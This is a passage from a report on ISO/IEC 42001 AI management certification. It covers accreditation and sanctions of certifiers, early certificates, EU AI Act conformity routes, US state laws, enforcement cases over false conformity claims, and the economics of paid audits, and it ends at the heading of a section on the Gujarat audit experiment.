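ANAB classes a nonconformity as major if it raises significant doubt about the credibility of the certifier's certificates. The certifier normally has 60 days to show that it has fixed the problem and dealt with the cause. It has 90 days for a minor nonconformity, which becomes major if the certifier misses the deadline. A certifier that doesn't resolve a major nonconformity in time is recommended for suspension.

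A suspended certifier may not issue new accredited certificates in the affected field, but it must keep auditing existing clients, whose certificates remain valid. If its accreditation is withdrawn, the certifier has 90 days to make every reasonable effort to withdraw its accredited certificates, and its clients can move to another accredited certifier. ANAB publishes the certifier's name, the date and a broad reason, such as unpaid bills or nonconformance. The assessment stays confidential, so buyers may not learn exactly what the certifier did.

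UKAS suspensions usually end within three months and can last up to nine, according to UKAS's *Sanctions*. UKAS's published quarterly totals add up to nine full suspensions and nine full withdrawals for certification bodies between January 2020 and September 2026. Five of the nine suspensions date from 2026. Over the whole period, UKAS imposed 188 full suspensions on organisations of all kinds, most of them testing and medical laboratories.

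Nine withdrawals in almost seven years is not many, but it shows that UKAS sometimes uses its strongest sanction. The totals leave out partial suspensions and cover certifiers in every field, and they can't be converted to a rate without the number of certifiers UKAS supervises. A low number could mean that certifiers behave well or that UKAS is lenient.

### Who checks the accreditation bodies

Accreditation bodies evaluate one another against ISO/IEC 17011, with the help of six regional groups. Those that pass can join an arrangement whose members recognise each other's accreditations. This lets a hospital in Leeds treat a certificate issued under ANAB's accreditation much like one issued under UKAS's. DQS, a German certifier with ANAB accreditation for AI management systems, uses the arrangement to assure customers that its certificates are recognised internationally.

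Until the end of 2025, the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) ran the arrangement for certifiers, and its sister organisation, ILAC, ran the one for laboratories. On 1 January 2026, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated, a non-profit society registered in New Zealand, replaced both (Global ACI, *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated launch unifies international accreditation organisations*, 2026). Existing accreditations and the peer evaluation system carried over. According to ANAB's *Global Accreditation Cooperation*, the old IAF and ILAC marks will probably remain in use until January 2029 or later, so an IAF mark on a certificate from 2027 will be no reason to doubt it.

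Peers are well placed to understand the work they evaluate, but they share an interest in the arrangement's reputation, and no independent body oversees them. Recognition can also spread weaknesses, because ANAB may accept another member's assessment of a certifier in place of its own. If that member was lax, ANAB could grant the use of its symbol based on a mistaken assessment.

### How accreditation for AI certificates began

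Sigman recalls that before the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001 was officially out, one organisation declared itself the first to hold a certificate for the standard, which left many people confused about what an accredited certificate was.

ISO and IEC published the standard in December 2023, and ANAB opened an accreditation programme for it the following month. According to an early progress report, ANSI's *ISO/IEC 42001*, fifteen certifiers had applied and a few were close to finishing the process. Amazon's cloud business announced an accredited certificate in November 2024, and the AI developer Anthropic followed in January 2025.

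In Canada, by contrast, SCC accredited its first AI certifier, MHM Advisory, while ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for such certifiers, was still in draft. In Sartoretto's *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness*, Elias Rafoul, SCC's head of accreditation, explains that SCC did not need to wait because a pilot had produced enough evidence to set expectations for competence and for observing audits. The final standard came out in July 2025.

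UKAS was slower. In September 2025 it had seven certifiers near the end of its pilot and 12 more behind them, and was watching audits in Britain, the United States, China and India. BSI, the British standards body's certification business, finished first, after what UKAS describes as a detailed assessment during and after the pilot. BSI announced this accreditation and one from RvA on 25 November 2025, in ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA* (2025). An article from CEPA, a policy institute, dates the UKAS accreditation to January 2026, which must be too late because BSI had already announced it.

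More certifiers arrived in 2026. BSI (2026) reported a third accreditation, from ANAB, in March. NABCB issued its checklist for AI certifiers in April. In July, Bureau Veritas' *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* (2026) advertised an accreditation from Italy's Accredia. The American accounting firm Aprio was accredited at the end of that month, according to O'Bannon's *Aprio Accredited to Certify Organizations On International AI Governance Standard* (2026). UKAS's *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)* now describes the British pilot as complete, and UKAS handles applications routinely.

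### Certificates older than the certifier rules

Amazon's and Anthropic's certificates were issued before ISO/IEC 42006 was published in July 2025, so neither certifier could have followed the published version. This doesn't invalidate the certificates or their accreditation, which rested on ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard, and on whatever the accreditation body added. But a buyer can't assume that those first audits followed ISO/IEC 42006's binding table of audit times, or that the auditors met its AI-specific entry criteria.

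The gap is closing gradually. ANAB's *ISO/IEC 42001* now lists ISO/IEC 42006 among its requirements for certifiers, along with ANAB's own Accreditation Rule 59. In Canada, MHM Advisory had to move to the final text of ISO/IEC 42006, and SCC assesses new applicants against it from the start. On the three-year cycle, a company certified in November 2024 would normally have its next full audit in the second half of 2027, so some early certificate holders may not go through a complete audit under the new rules until then.

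ANAB does not let a certifier put the ANAB symbol on a certificate dated before the certifier's accreditation. Clients whose audits ANAB watched during the assessment can get an accredited certificate straight away. Other clients must first pass another audit, which can be a surveillance audit. ANAB can make an exception for a certifier that already had accreditation for the same standard from another member of the recognition arrangement.

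Suppose a certifier without accreditation gives Pellworth a certificate in March 2025 and gains ANAB's accreditation in December. Pellworth's certificate remains unaccredited at first. If Pellworth passes its surveillance audit in February 2026, it can get a new certificate with the accreditation symbol without repeating the original full audit.

### What the Canadian pilot found

SCC began its pilot before ISO/IEC 42001 was published and ran it on two tracks. On one, assessors assessed organisations' management systems against the draft standard. On the other, they reviewed AI products and services using the approach of ISO/IEC 17065, the product certification standard. SCC wanted to see how an organisation's management controls connected to evidence about its products.

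According to Sartoretto, organisations need an inventory of their AI systems and a record of where their data came from and what happened to it. They also need to manage the risks of models they rent from other companies and to manage changes carefully. SCC tightened its expectations for evidence and clarified what auditors should know.

SCC concluded that ISO/IEC 42001 is general by design and that, in higher-risk cases, it should be paired with a sector-specific or application-specific scheme that adds testable criteria and sampling rules. Forestry and food safety already have such schemes.

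A recruitment scheme might require testing Pellworth's software on 1,000 pairs of job applications that differ only in a career break, and limit how far apart the software may rank the two applications in each pair. An auditor would then have a number to check, and Pellworth could fail. The accreditation body's assessor would also have an easier job, because it is simpler to check whether an auditor applied a test properly than whether the auditor judged a risk assessment reasonably. Such a scheme would supply much of what the general certificate lacks, but it would require agreement on the numbers for every sector.

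Sartoretto, who works in communications at SCC, does not report the number of participating organisations or the results of the product reviews. The advice is plausible, but Sartoretto gives no data on how much a sector scheme improves an audit.

### How many certificates there are

The ISO Survey, the main international count of management system certificates, left out the AI standard for nearly three years after the standard was published. GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025), a summary of the previous edition, lists 16 standards, and ISO/IEC 42001 is not among them. The edition released in autumn 2026 is the first to include it, according to Global ACI's *ISO Survey 2025* (2026). That edition counts more than 3.28 million certificates valid on 31 December 2025 across all its standards. The headline figures are for quality, environmental and workplace safety management, so anyone who needs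 the AI figure would need to take it from the survey's tables.

Other published figures are much less reliable. In October 2026 Aventra Group, a Malaysian technology company, claimed in a press release carried in LiveNews.co.nz's *Among the Giants* (2026) that it was among "fewer than 400 organizations worldwide" with the certificate. A press release is a poor source for a world total, especially when the company issuing it has an incentive to make its own certificate look rare. If the figure is even roughly right, AI certification is far less common than information security certification, for which GlobalSTD shows 96,709 certificates for 2024.

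The survey also has weaknesses. Its count of certificates for ISO 9001, the quality management standard, rose 76%, from 837,978 in 2023 to 1,474,118 in 2024. Changes in who reported their data are a much more likely cause than companies adopting quality management that quickly, and similar changes could distort any trend in AI certificates over the next few years. The number of certificates also differs from the number of companies or sites. For example, the 96,709 security certificates covered 179,877 sites.

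Certifiers are easier to count than certificates because accreditation bodies publish directories, but adding the directories together would count some firms more than once. BSI, for example, has three accreditations for AI, and the American firm Schellman, which ANAB accredits, was also among the first seven in the UKAS pilot. At least five accreditation bodies, in the United States, Canada, Britain, the Netherlands and Italy, have accredited certifiers for the AI standard. Their locations don't show where the certified companies are, since certifiers work across borders.

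Nobody can work out what share of AI certificates is accredited, because only the accredited ones can be counted, even in principle. The ISO Survey includes only certificates from certifiers accredited by members of the recognition arrangement, and unaccredited certifiers have no duty to report to anyone. Self-declarations are just as hard to count. A list of valid certificates also omits companies that sought certification and failed. *A Layered Accountability Architecture Framework for LLM Applications*, or *LAAF* (2026), describes the evidence on adoption as thin because accredited certification started only in 2024 and 2025.

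Unaccredited certifiers still cause plenty of alarm. In an announcement in ITWeb, BSI raised the prospect of a "wild west" of unchecked providers, and MHM Advisory's Jose Costa, quoted by Sartoretto, warned of cheap offers without accreditation. Sigman advises companies to hire an accredited certifier, and his employer, Schellman, is one. All three would gain if buyers took the advice. They are right that no outsider has checked an unaccredited certifier's competence or impartiality, but they offer no comparison of audits showing that such certifiers miss more problems.

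### What the named companies have had certified

According to CEPA, Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM all had certificates by the second half of 2026. The table lists them with Suprema, a South Korean maker of fingerprint and face recognition equipment. Lagonsin (2026) reported Suprema's certificate in *Suprema wins AI governance certification for access control*.

| Company | Announced or reported | Certifier and accreditation body | Scope |
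|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon (AWS) | November 2024 | Accredited, according to AWS; look for the names on the certificate | Four services: Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe |
| Anthropic | January 2025 | Schellman, accredited by ANAB | "Our AI management system"; look for the exact scope on the certificate |
| Google and Microsoft | By the second half of 2026 | Look for the names on the certificates | Parts of their AI operations |
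| OpenAI and IBM | By the second half of 2026 | Look for the names on the certificates | Look for the scope on the certificates |
| Suprema | July 2026 | An unnamed "independent accredited third-party body" | AI used across the BioStation and BioEntry series and the BioStar platform |

Amazon's scope is the easiest to use. The 2024 list included Bedrock, which gives customers access to AI models; Q Business, an assistant for office work; Textract, which reads documents; and Transcribe, which turns speech into text. It did not include Rekognition, Amazon's image analysis service. AWS also reported that its first surveillance audit, in November 2025, ended with no findings, a result that covers only the parts of the system the auditors examined.

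Anthropic (2025) names both its certifier and the accreditation body, so an outsider can check the claim. It describes the certificate as independent validation of its framework for managing AI risks, and lists "rigorous testing and monitoring to verify systems behave as intended" among the framework's elements. On that element, the certificate can only be a finding about Anthropic's processes for testing and monitoring its models, though a reader could take it as a finding about the models themselves.

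Anthropic's announcement refers readers to its Trust Center for the certificate itself. Anthropic later listed the certificate in a help article on its commercial products, and it covers consumer products elsewhere. Whether the free version of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, is in scope depends on the wording of the certificate, not on where the help pages list it. Secondary registers can also mislead about dates. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) has an entry for the certificate dated 21 October 2025, nine months after Anthropic announced it.

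Suprema's certificate may be as good as the others, but the word "accredited" does not show who accredited the certifier or whether the accreditation covers ISO/IEC 42001 or some other standard.

Far more organisations say they are "aligning" with ISO/IEC 42001 than could hold a certificate. In 2025, 26% of business leaders told BSI that their organisation was taking steps to align to the standard, which could mean anything from holding a meeting to hiring an auditor. Organisations involved in accreditation also use the word loosely. ANSI writes that the standard "aligns with" government initiatives such as the EU AI Act, but CEPA points out that it is not interchangeable with the European standard written to support that Act. SCC describes its pilot's product reviews as "aligned to ISO/IEC 17065", presumably meaning that they followed that standard as far as a trial could.

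### Why suppliers want a certificate, and how to check one

Much of the demand for certification comes from large customers. Microsoft sets conditions for companies that handle its data through its Supplier Security and Privacy Assurance programme. Version 10 of the programme added requirements on AI. Sigman reports that suppliers with certain high-risk uses must obtain certification to ISO/IEC 42001, which makes an otherwise voluntary standard a condition of their work for Microsoft.

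Other sellers hope the certificate will spare them questions. Aventra promises in a press release that customers can, "on day one", bypass supplier reviews that take months. A hospital that accepted such an offer would give up its best chance to ask about what a certificate leaves out, such as the product's error rate. It could reasonably skip asking whether the supplier has an AI policy and someone in charge of it, because the auditors have already asked that.

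Purchasing departments can automate part of the check. IAF (2025) describes a service that connects its database of accredited certificates, IAF CertSearch, to a buyer's purchasing software. This helps buyers notice certificates that expire or disappear after the contract is signed. Someone still has to read the certificate to check its scope.

Say the hospital group receives a certificate from Pellworth that covers information security and AI management together, with an ANAB symbol at the bottom. It should first find out which of the two standards the accreditation covers. ANAB allows combined certificates on which only some of the standards are accredited, as long as the certificate makes clear which ones. The hospital group can then look up the certifier in ANAB's online directory and filter it by ISO/IEC 42001. For a British accreditation, it would use the category listing on the UKAS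 website. Both sites also show whether the certifier is suspended.

The hospital should also compare the date of Pellworth's certificate with the date of the certifier's accreditation in the directory. If the certificate is older, the hospital should ask the certifier how the certificate came to carry ANAB's symbol, and ask ANAB too if the answer is vague.

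## What laws and courts accept as proof of conformity

Legislators, unlike buyers, have to specify what counts as proof of conformity, and so far they have given ISO/IEC 42001 certificates little formal weight. The European Union's AI Act lets the providers of most listed high-risk systems assess themselves, and it gives its main legal advantage to companies that follow other standards. American states have tried approaches ranging from a legal defence for companies that follow a recognised framework to compulsory outside audits. US enforcement agencies have also pursued companies over claims to follow a standard, and those cases are the best guide to when such a claim can be proved false.

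### Who assesses a high-risk system in the EU

The AI Act places most of its duties on "high-risk" systems, which fall into two groups. Annex III lists uses such as biometrics, education, employment, credit scoring and law enforcement. Annex I lists existing product laws, such as those on medical devices, and AI that works as a safety component of products under those laws can be high-risk. For both groups, the provider must meet requirements on risk management, data, documentation, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity, and show that it meets them before selling the system.

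The type of system determines who assesses it. The table is based on *Article 43*, the European Commission's online copy of the Act's rules on conformity assessment, and on the changes made by *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. A notified body is an organisation that a national authority has designated to assess conformity under an EU law.

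| Type of system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Biometrics, if the provider has fully applied the official European standards | The provider itself (Annex VI) or a notified body (Annex VII), as the provider prefers |
| Biometrics, if those standards are missing or the provider has applied only part of them | A notified body |
| Every other use in Annex III | The provider itself |
| AI in products under Section A of Annex I | Whoever the law on that product requires, with the AI Act's requirements added |

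If Pellworth sells its ranking software in the EU, the software falls in the third row. Under the internal control procedure in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VI*, Pellworth checks its own quality management system, examines its technical documentation against the Act's requirements, and confirms that its design process and its monitoring after sale match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the product. No outsider has to review the documentation first, and if Pellworth paid a private auditor to do so, the Act would give the auditor's opinion no special status.

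This is a self-declaration, but it carries much more weight than one made under ISO/IEC 17050. The law prescribes the supporting documents, the authorities can demand them, and a provider that breaches its duties risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (or, for small companies, whichever is lower). The risk of a fine gives Pellworth a reason to be honest only if someone is likely to check its declaration.

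The Commission can move the other Annex III uses from self-assessment ("internal control") to the notified-body procedure without a new law. It must first consider how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether there are enough notified bodies. The second factor suggests that legislators allowed self-assessment partly because there were too few assessors.

The Act is stricter than ISO/IEC 42001 about changes to the product. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, whereas Pellworth might retrain its software without telling its ISO certifier. The Act exempts changes to systems that continue to learn after sale, if the provider specified the changes in advance and documented them.

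### What a notified body can do

According to the European Commission's *Annex VII*, a notified body examines the provider's quality management system and the AI system's technical documentation, then keeps the quality system under surveillance. It can also go much further than an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor has to. Where necessary, it can get access to the training and test data, and it can require more tests. If the provider's tests do not satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself. As a last resort, it can ask for access to the trained model. These powers also apply to AI in the Annex I products, and the Digital Omnibus made clear that the assessment of these products includes the quality management system.

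But many of those products will never reach a notified body. Some product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it has applied the official standards, and the Omnibus confirms that adding a high-risk AI component does not remove that option. To use it for such a product, the manufacturer must also have applied official standards, or Commission specifications, that cover all the AI Act's requirements for the system.

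A body can be designated under the AI Act without accreditation. Applicants submit an accreditation certificate or, if they have none, other evidence of their competence, and the national authority decides. But designation is more specific about technology than accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 is. A new annex gives separate codes to systems that process structured data, text, or images and video, to generative AI, and to emerging types such as agents. A notified body may assess only the types it is designated for. Bodies that already work under the product laws can for now assess AI in the products those laws cover if an authority has checked their independence and competence, but they must apply for designation under the Act by 28 January 2028.

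A provider normally chooses and pays its notified body, much as Pellworth chooses and pays its certifier. The Act makes two exceptions. First, if police, immigration or asylum authorities or EU institutions are going to use a biometric system, a public supervisory authority acts as the notified body. The second exception is new and covers most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. If such a system needs a third-party assessment, the Commission's AI Office is responsible for it. The Commission assigns the work to a notified body, which acts on its behalf and can lose the job immediately for doing it badly. The provider still pays the notified body directly.

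### Why an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is not enough

Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. It must include a strategy for complying with the Act, a clear division of responsibilities, monitoring after sale, and procedures for design, testing, data management and reporting serious incidents. Small and medium-sized enterprises can meet some of these requirements in a simplified way, unless they have partner or linked enterprises. With 200 employees, Pellworth might qualify, depending on its finances and owners.

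A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate will have much of this already, but the certificate does not settle whether it complies with the Act, because of how the Act uses standards. Under *Article 40*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a system that conforms to a "harmonised standard" is presumed to meet the legal requirements which that standard covers. The European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request. A harmonised standard gives the presumption only after the Commission has reviewed it and published a reference to it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards, the presumption moves the burden of proof to the authorities, who have to show that the product does not comply.

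ISO/IEC 42001 has no such status under the Act. The European Commission says the standard's goals and definitions "are not aligned" with the quality management system that the Act requires, so it asked for a new standard. Under ISO/IEC 42001, Pellworth sets its own risk criteria and can leave out controls if it justifies doing so. The Act starts from risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, and Pellworth must report serious incidents. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2026), a trial of self-assessment on emotion-recognition software, also warns that certification does not automatically bring compliance with the Act.

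CEN adopted ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard in March 2026, but it is not a harmonised standard for the AI Act, a distinction that could easily cause confusion. A supplier that advertises certification to the European version therefore has no legal advantage over one certified to the ISO version.

Even with a harmonised standard, the Act does not require a certificate for the presumption to apply. Pellworth gets the presumption if it meets the standard and can show that it does. A certificate may help persuade an inspector who doubts that Pellworth meets the standard.

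### The European standard for quality management

The standard the Commission requested is EN 18286, *Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, which was called prEN 18286 while it was a draft. It applies to organisations that provide AI systems in any sector. *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, by the law firm CMS, describes the October 2025 draft as turning Article 17 into controls that organisations can implement and audit.

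The European standards bodies approved EN 18286, a quality management standard, in June 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), and had published it by the end of July. The legally important step came on 14 October, when the Official Journal published the reference to the standard, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert. Guidance that describes EN 18286 as a draft, or as still waiting for its reference, is therefore out of date.

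The legal effect of that reference is less clear than the announcements suggest. Article 40 grants the presumption for the requirements in Section 2 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, and the European Commission's request to the standards bodies mentions Articles 9 to 15, which are in that section. Article 17 is in Section 3. Read literally, a company that meets EN 18286 gets no presumption under Article 40 that it meets Article 17, the duty the standard was written for. The Omnibus directs the Commission to request further standards that would give a presumption for both sections, so the legislators may have a broader reading in mind, but they did not change the original sentence. An authority would probably find it hard to fault a company for following a standard that the Commission had reviewed and cited, but the point is not settled.

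EN 18286 alone also does not let biometric providers assess themselves instead of using a notified body. For that, they need harmonised standards for the system requirements, such as accuracy and human oversight, which a quality management standard like EN 18286 does not replace.

These standards can determine who has to prove what, so it matters who writes them and how openly. The Commission's observers attend the drafting meetings, but the standards are written by experts from industry, academia and civil society who join through national standards bodies. In November 2026 the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the process more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

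### When the EU duties begin

The high-risk duties were due to apply to Annex III uses from August 2026. The Omnibus, citing late standards and delays in setting up national assessment arrangements, moved that date to 2 December 2027 and set 2 August 2028 for AI in Annex I products. As of December 2026, no provider has had to complete either conformity procedure, so nobody can compare the safety of self-assessed systems with that of systems a notified body has examined.

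Systems already on the market get more time. If Pellworth starts selling its software in the EU before December 2027, the high-risk rules will apply to it only once Pellworth significantly changes the design. For systems intended for public authorities, providers and authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed. A public hospital in Dublin could therefore lawfully buy ranking software in 2027 that nobody, including Pellworth, had assessed under the Act. Until the duties begin, a voluntary certificate may be the only outside check, so it may be more useful to a buyer than its legal status suggests.

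### American states: defences, disclosure and audits

Texas law can protect companies that follow an AI risk management framework, without requiring anyone to confirm that they do. The state's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, prohibits certain harmful uses of AI, such as developing a system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. A company can escape liability if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and "substantially complies" with either NIST's generative AI profile, which supplements the AI Risk Management Framework, or another nationally or internationally recognised AI risk management framework.

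The Texas defence does not require a certificate or an auditor, accredited or not. The statute does not name ISO/IEC 42001, but the standard could reasonably count as "another" framework, and a certificate could then serve as evidence. Relying on the NIST profile may be harder. According to Dhiman, it suggests more than 200 actions, all voluntary, so a court would have to decide how many make compliance "substantial". The company must also have found the problem itself, so a company that learned of its violation from a news report could not use this part of the defence, however good its policies.

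Colorado's original AI law, passed in 2024, went further towards recognising ISO/IEC 42001. It named both that standard and the NIST framework as a basis for a defence, again without requiring certification. Dhiman reports that the state repealed and replaced the law in 2026. Sales material that still presents ISO/IEC 42001 as protection under the 2024 law is wrong, and a company that sought certification for that reason should check what protection the new law provides.

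California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of the most capable AI models. The largest of them must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they incorporate national and international standards and how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. The law sets no qualifications for the third parties. It also does not specify which standards to use or require certification, so a developer could comply by describing a fairly modest use of standards. But SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about whether a developer is complying with its own framework, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The state's attorney general can therefore check whether a developer is following a standard that its published framework promises to follow.

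Illinois requires more than publication. Its SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028. An independent auditor has no stake in the developer but may still know little about frontier models, so comparing an Illinois audit with an accredited one requires checking what qualifications the statute requires of auditors and who verifies them.

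At the federal level, outside audits depend on a voluntary agreement. On 3 December 2026 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls, which the auditors would presumably use, are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the hiring deadline. Neither deadline includes requirements for accreditation or qualifications, so "outside auditor" could mean anything from a specialist testing laboratory to an accounting firm new to AI.

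### When "we follow" becomes a statement of fact

Laws that accept self-declarations depend on someone being able to punish false declarations. Two American cybersecurity cases partly show how this works, though neither produced a verdict.

Illumina sold DNA sequencing machines to US government agencies. In July 2025 it agreed to pay $9.8 million to settle claims under the False Claims Act, which penalises companies that knowingly make false claims for federal money. The Department of Justice alleged that between 2016 and 2023 Illumina had sold machines whose software had security weaknesses, without an adequate programme to find and fix them. It also alleged that the company had falsely said the software adhered to cybersecurity standards, including those of ISO and NIST.

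The government contended that the claims for payment were false whether or not a breach had occurred, because the agencies had not received what Illumina said it was selling. A former Illumina manager started the case and received $1.9 million of the settlement. Illumina did not admit liability, and no court decided what "adhered" required, so the case is better evidence of what prosecutors will pursue than of what they can prove. The same law applies to US defence contractors, who report their own scores against a NIST security standard.

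The SolarWinds case came closer to testing a claim of conformity itself. SolarWinds sold network software that Russian hackers had used to get into government agencies and companies. A security statement on its website said that it followed the NIST Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary guide separate from NIST's AI framework. In October 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued the company and its head of security for misleading investors. As evidence against the NIST claim, the SEC cited a 2019 internal review that found the company had a practice in place for only 21 of 325 controls.

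SolarWinds replied that the review had used a different NIST document, a catalogue of controls for federal systems. It had been scoring itself against the Cybersecurity Framework, and argued that this was what following the framework meant. This is a decent argument, because the framework is a tool for organising and assessing security work and sets no pass mark, so a company can use it conscientiously and still score poorly. But a customer who reads "we follow" on a security page will probably take it to mean that the security is good.

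In July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the SEC's case against SolarWinds but let the fraud claim over the security statement proceed. He relied on the statement's specific descriptions of the company's access controls and password practices, not on the sentence about NIST. The SEC had pointed to internal records that contradicted those descriptions. He rejected the claims over general assurances in press releases, blog posts and podcasts because he considered them too vague for investors to rely on. The SEC dropped the rest of the case in November 2025, without any payment by SolarWinds, so the court never decided what "follows" means in the NIST sentence.

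How easily a claim by Pellworth could be shown to be false depends largely on its wording. "We take the NIST framework seriously" is almost impossible to disprove. "We follow the NIST framework" would be false if nobody at Pellworth had ever used it, but open to argument if the company had used it badly. "Our management system conforms to ISO/IEC 42001" is the easiest to test, because that standard, unlike the NIST framework, sets requirements. Adding "certified" makes the claim rely on the certifier's statement as well, which can also be false, as the Federal Trade Commission's action against the privacy-seal company TRUSTe showed.

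In both cases, much of the evidence came from inside the company, from a former manager at Illumina and from internal documents at SolarWinds. A hospital buying from Pellworth has no such access, but it can make the claim easier to enforce. It could have Pellworth state in the contract that the management system covering the ranking software conforms to ISO/IEC 42001:2023 on the date of signature, and promise to report any lapse within 30 days. If the statement proves false, the hospital can sue for breach of contract without having to argue about what "aligned" meant.

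## Theory and field experiments on the accuracy of paid audits

A company that advertises a certificate is citing the result of an audit it paid for. Economists have studied what buyers can learn from such signals since the 1970s, and a few have returned to audited sites to measure how accurate the auditors' reports were. The best experiment concerns pollution from factories, mostly textile mills, in the Indian state of Gujarat. The factories chose and paid their auditors, much as AI companies choose and pay their certifiers.

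### When a certificate carries information

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence showed how a costly action can reveal something that buyers cannot see. In his main example, education, employers can't observe how productive an applicant will be, but if able people need less effort to earn a degree, they may be the only ones who find it worth getting. Employers can then treat the degree as a sign of ability, even if the applicant learned nothing useful. For signalling to work in general, better sellers must have a lower marginal cost of signalling than worse ones, according to teaching notes from Appalachian State University.

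Suppose a certificate would bring any maker of hiring software £100,000 in extra profit, before the cost of getting it. Pellworth already manages its risks well and would spend £40,000 on fees and paperwork. Quorley, an invented rival, has no working controls and would have to spend £150,000 to build them. Pellworth buys a certificate, Quorley doesn't, and a hospital can tell the two apart. The certificate predicts safety only through a selection effect. Buying it was profitable only for the company that was already safer, and it didn't make that company any safer.

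If the auditors accept policies copied from a template, both companies can get certified for £30,000, and the certificate no longer distinguishes them. The result is worse if hospitals already know Pellworth so well that a certificate would add only £20,000 to its profit, while Quorley, which nobody trusts yet, would still gain £100,000. At that price only Quorley buys one, so a hospital would do better to avoid certified suppliers. Economists call this adverse selection, and something like it seems to have happened with privacy seals on websites.

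Some evidence suggests that a badge is worth most to little-known sellers. Elfenbein and McManus (2013), in *Market Structure, Reputation, and the Value of Quality Certification*, studied the "top rated seller" badge on eBay's British site. The badge helped sellers with short track records more than established ones, and was more helpful in categories where few others had it. This doesn't show adverse selection, because a short record isn't necessarily a bad one. But AI certificates are still rare and many AI companies are young, so companies are probably strongly tempted to get one cheaply now.

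The audit fee won't stop Quorley from getting certified. Audit time depends mainly on headcount and AI role, so good and bad companies of the same size face similar bills. Any extra cost to Quorley must come from preparing for the audit and the risk of failing it, which both depend on how strict the auditors are.

### What a pass is worth

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 organisations, 700 control their risks adequately. An audit passes 95% of those, or 665, and 60% of the other 300, or 180. Of the 845 certified organisations, 665 are adequate, so a buyer who knows only that a supplier is certified should put the chance that it is adequate at about 79%, up from 70%. This calculation uses Bayes' rule, the standard method of revising a probability in the light of evidence. If the audit passes only 20% of the inadequate organisations, it certifies 60 of them and the chance rises to about 92%.

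The value of the lenient audit depends almost entirely on the share of inadequate organisations it passes. Passing every adequate organisation, instead of 95% of them, would add less than one percentage point to that value.

If all 1,000 organisations declare conformity, the chance that a declaring organisation is adequate stays at 70%. If fear of a lawsuit keeps 100 of the 300 inadequate ones from declaring, that chance rises to about 78%, almost as high as after the lenient audit. An enforceable self-declaration may therefore be roughly as informative as a certificate from a lenient certifier.

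Adverse selection makes certificates even less reliable. If only half of the organisations that apply for a certificate are adequate, 61% of those that pass the lenient audit will be adequate, which is lower than the 70% for organisations picked at random. With the strict audit, the share would still be about 83%.

These percentages are all invented. Real ones are rare, because measuring them requires someone independent of the auditor to check the same organisations again.

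### The pressure to pass a paying client

A certifier that fails Quorley may lose the work of surveillance audits, recertification and certifying Quorley to other standards. Quorley can hire another certifier, and similar companies will hear which certifiers are lenient. Price competition also encourages lax audits, since a certifier that expects to pass the client anyway can save money by looking less closely. These pressures can weaken an audit without a bribe or even a conscious decision to be lenient.

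Audited firms almost always choose and pay their own auditors. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), the report on the Gujarat experiment, lists financial audits, credit ratings and ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, as examples. It also cites Strobl and Xia (2011), who compared two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies. One agency was paid by the companies and the other by investors. The gap between their ratings was wider where the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

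Certifiers can reasonably reply that a certificate sells only because buyers believe it, so a certifier that passes everyone will eventually have nothing to sell. In *The Market for Liars*, a theoretical paper on financial auditors, this argument applies to only some firms. Auditors with a reputation for honesty refuse bribes to protect that reputation, which lets them charge more. Auditors without one accept bribes because refusing them would never earn them a reputation for honesty. As honest auditors become more common, the premium for honesty eventually shrinks, which weakens the incentive to stay honest.

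A certifier needs buyers to believe it and sellers to hire it, and a reputation for being very strict may put off some sellers. In Bouvard and Levy's (2018) model, concern for reputation can lead a certifier to provide less accurate information. A competing certifier makes this less likely if each seller can use only one certifier, and more likely if sellers can get several certificates. For any single standard, AI companies are probably closer to the one-certifier case, though they are free to switch.

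Arthur Andersen, a large accounting firm, collapsed in 2002 after the Enron scandal. *Reputation Effects In The Market Of Certifiers* uses the episode to test whether clients prefer dishonest auditors. On the whole they did not, since demand fell for auditors with worse signals of quality. This is evidence for the certifiers' side, but it comes from a market where outsiders get some signals of quality, whereas certifiers of management systems have to keep their audit reports confidential.

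The other part of the reply is that accreditation subjects certifiers to impartiality rules and the threat of suspension. Gujarat had a similar system.

### The Gujarat experiment

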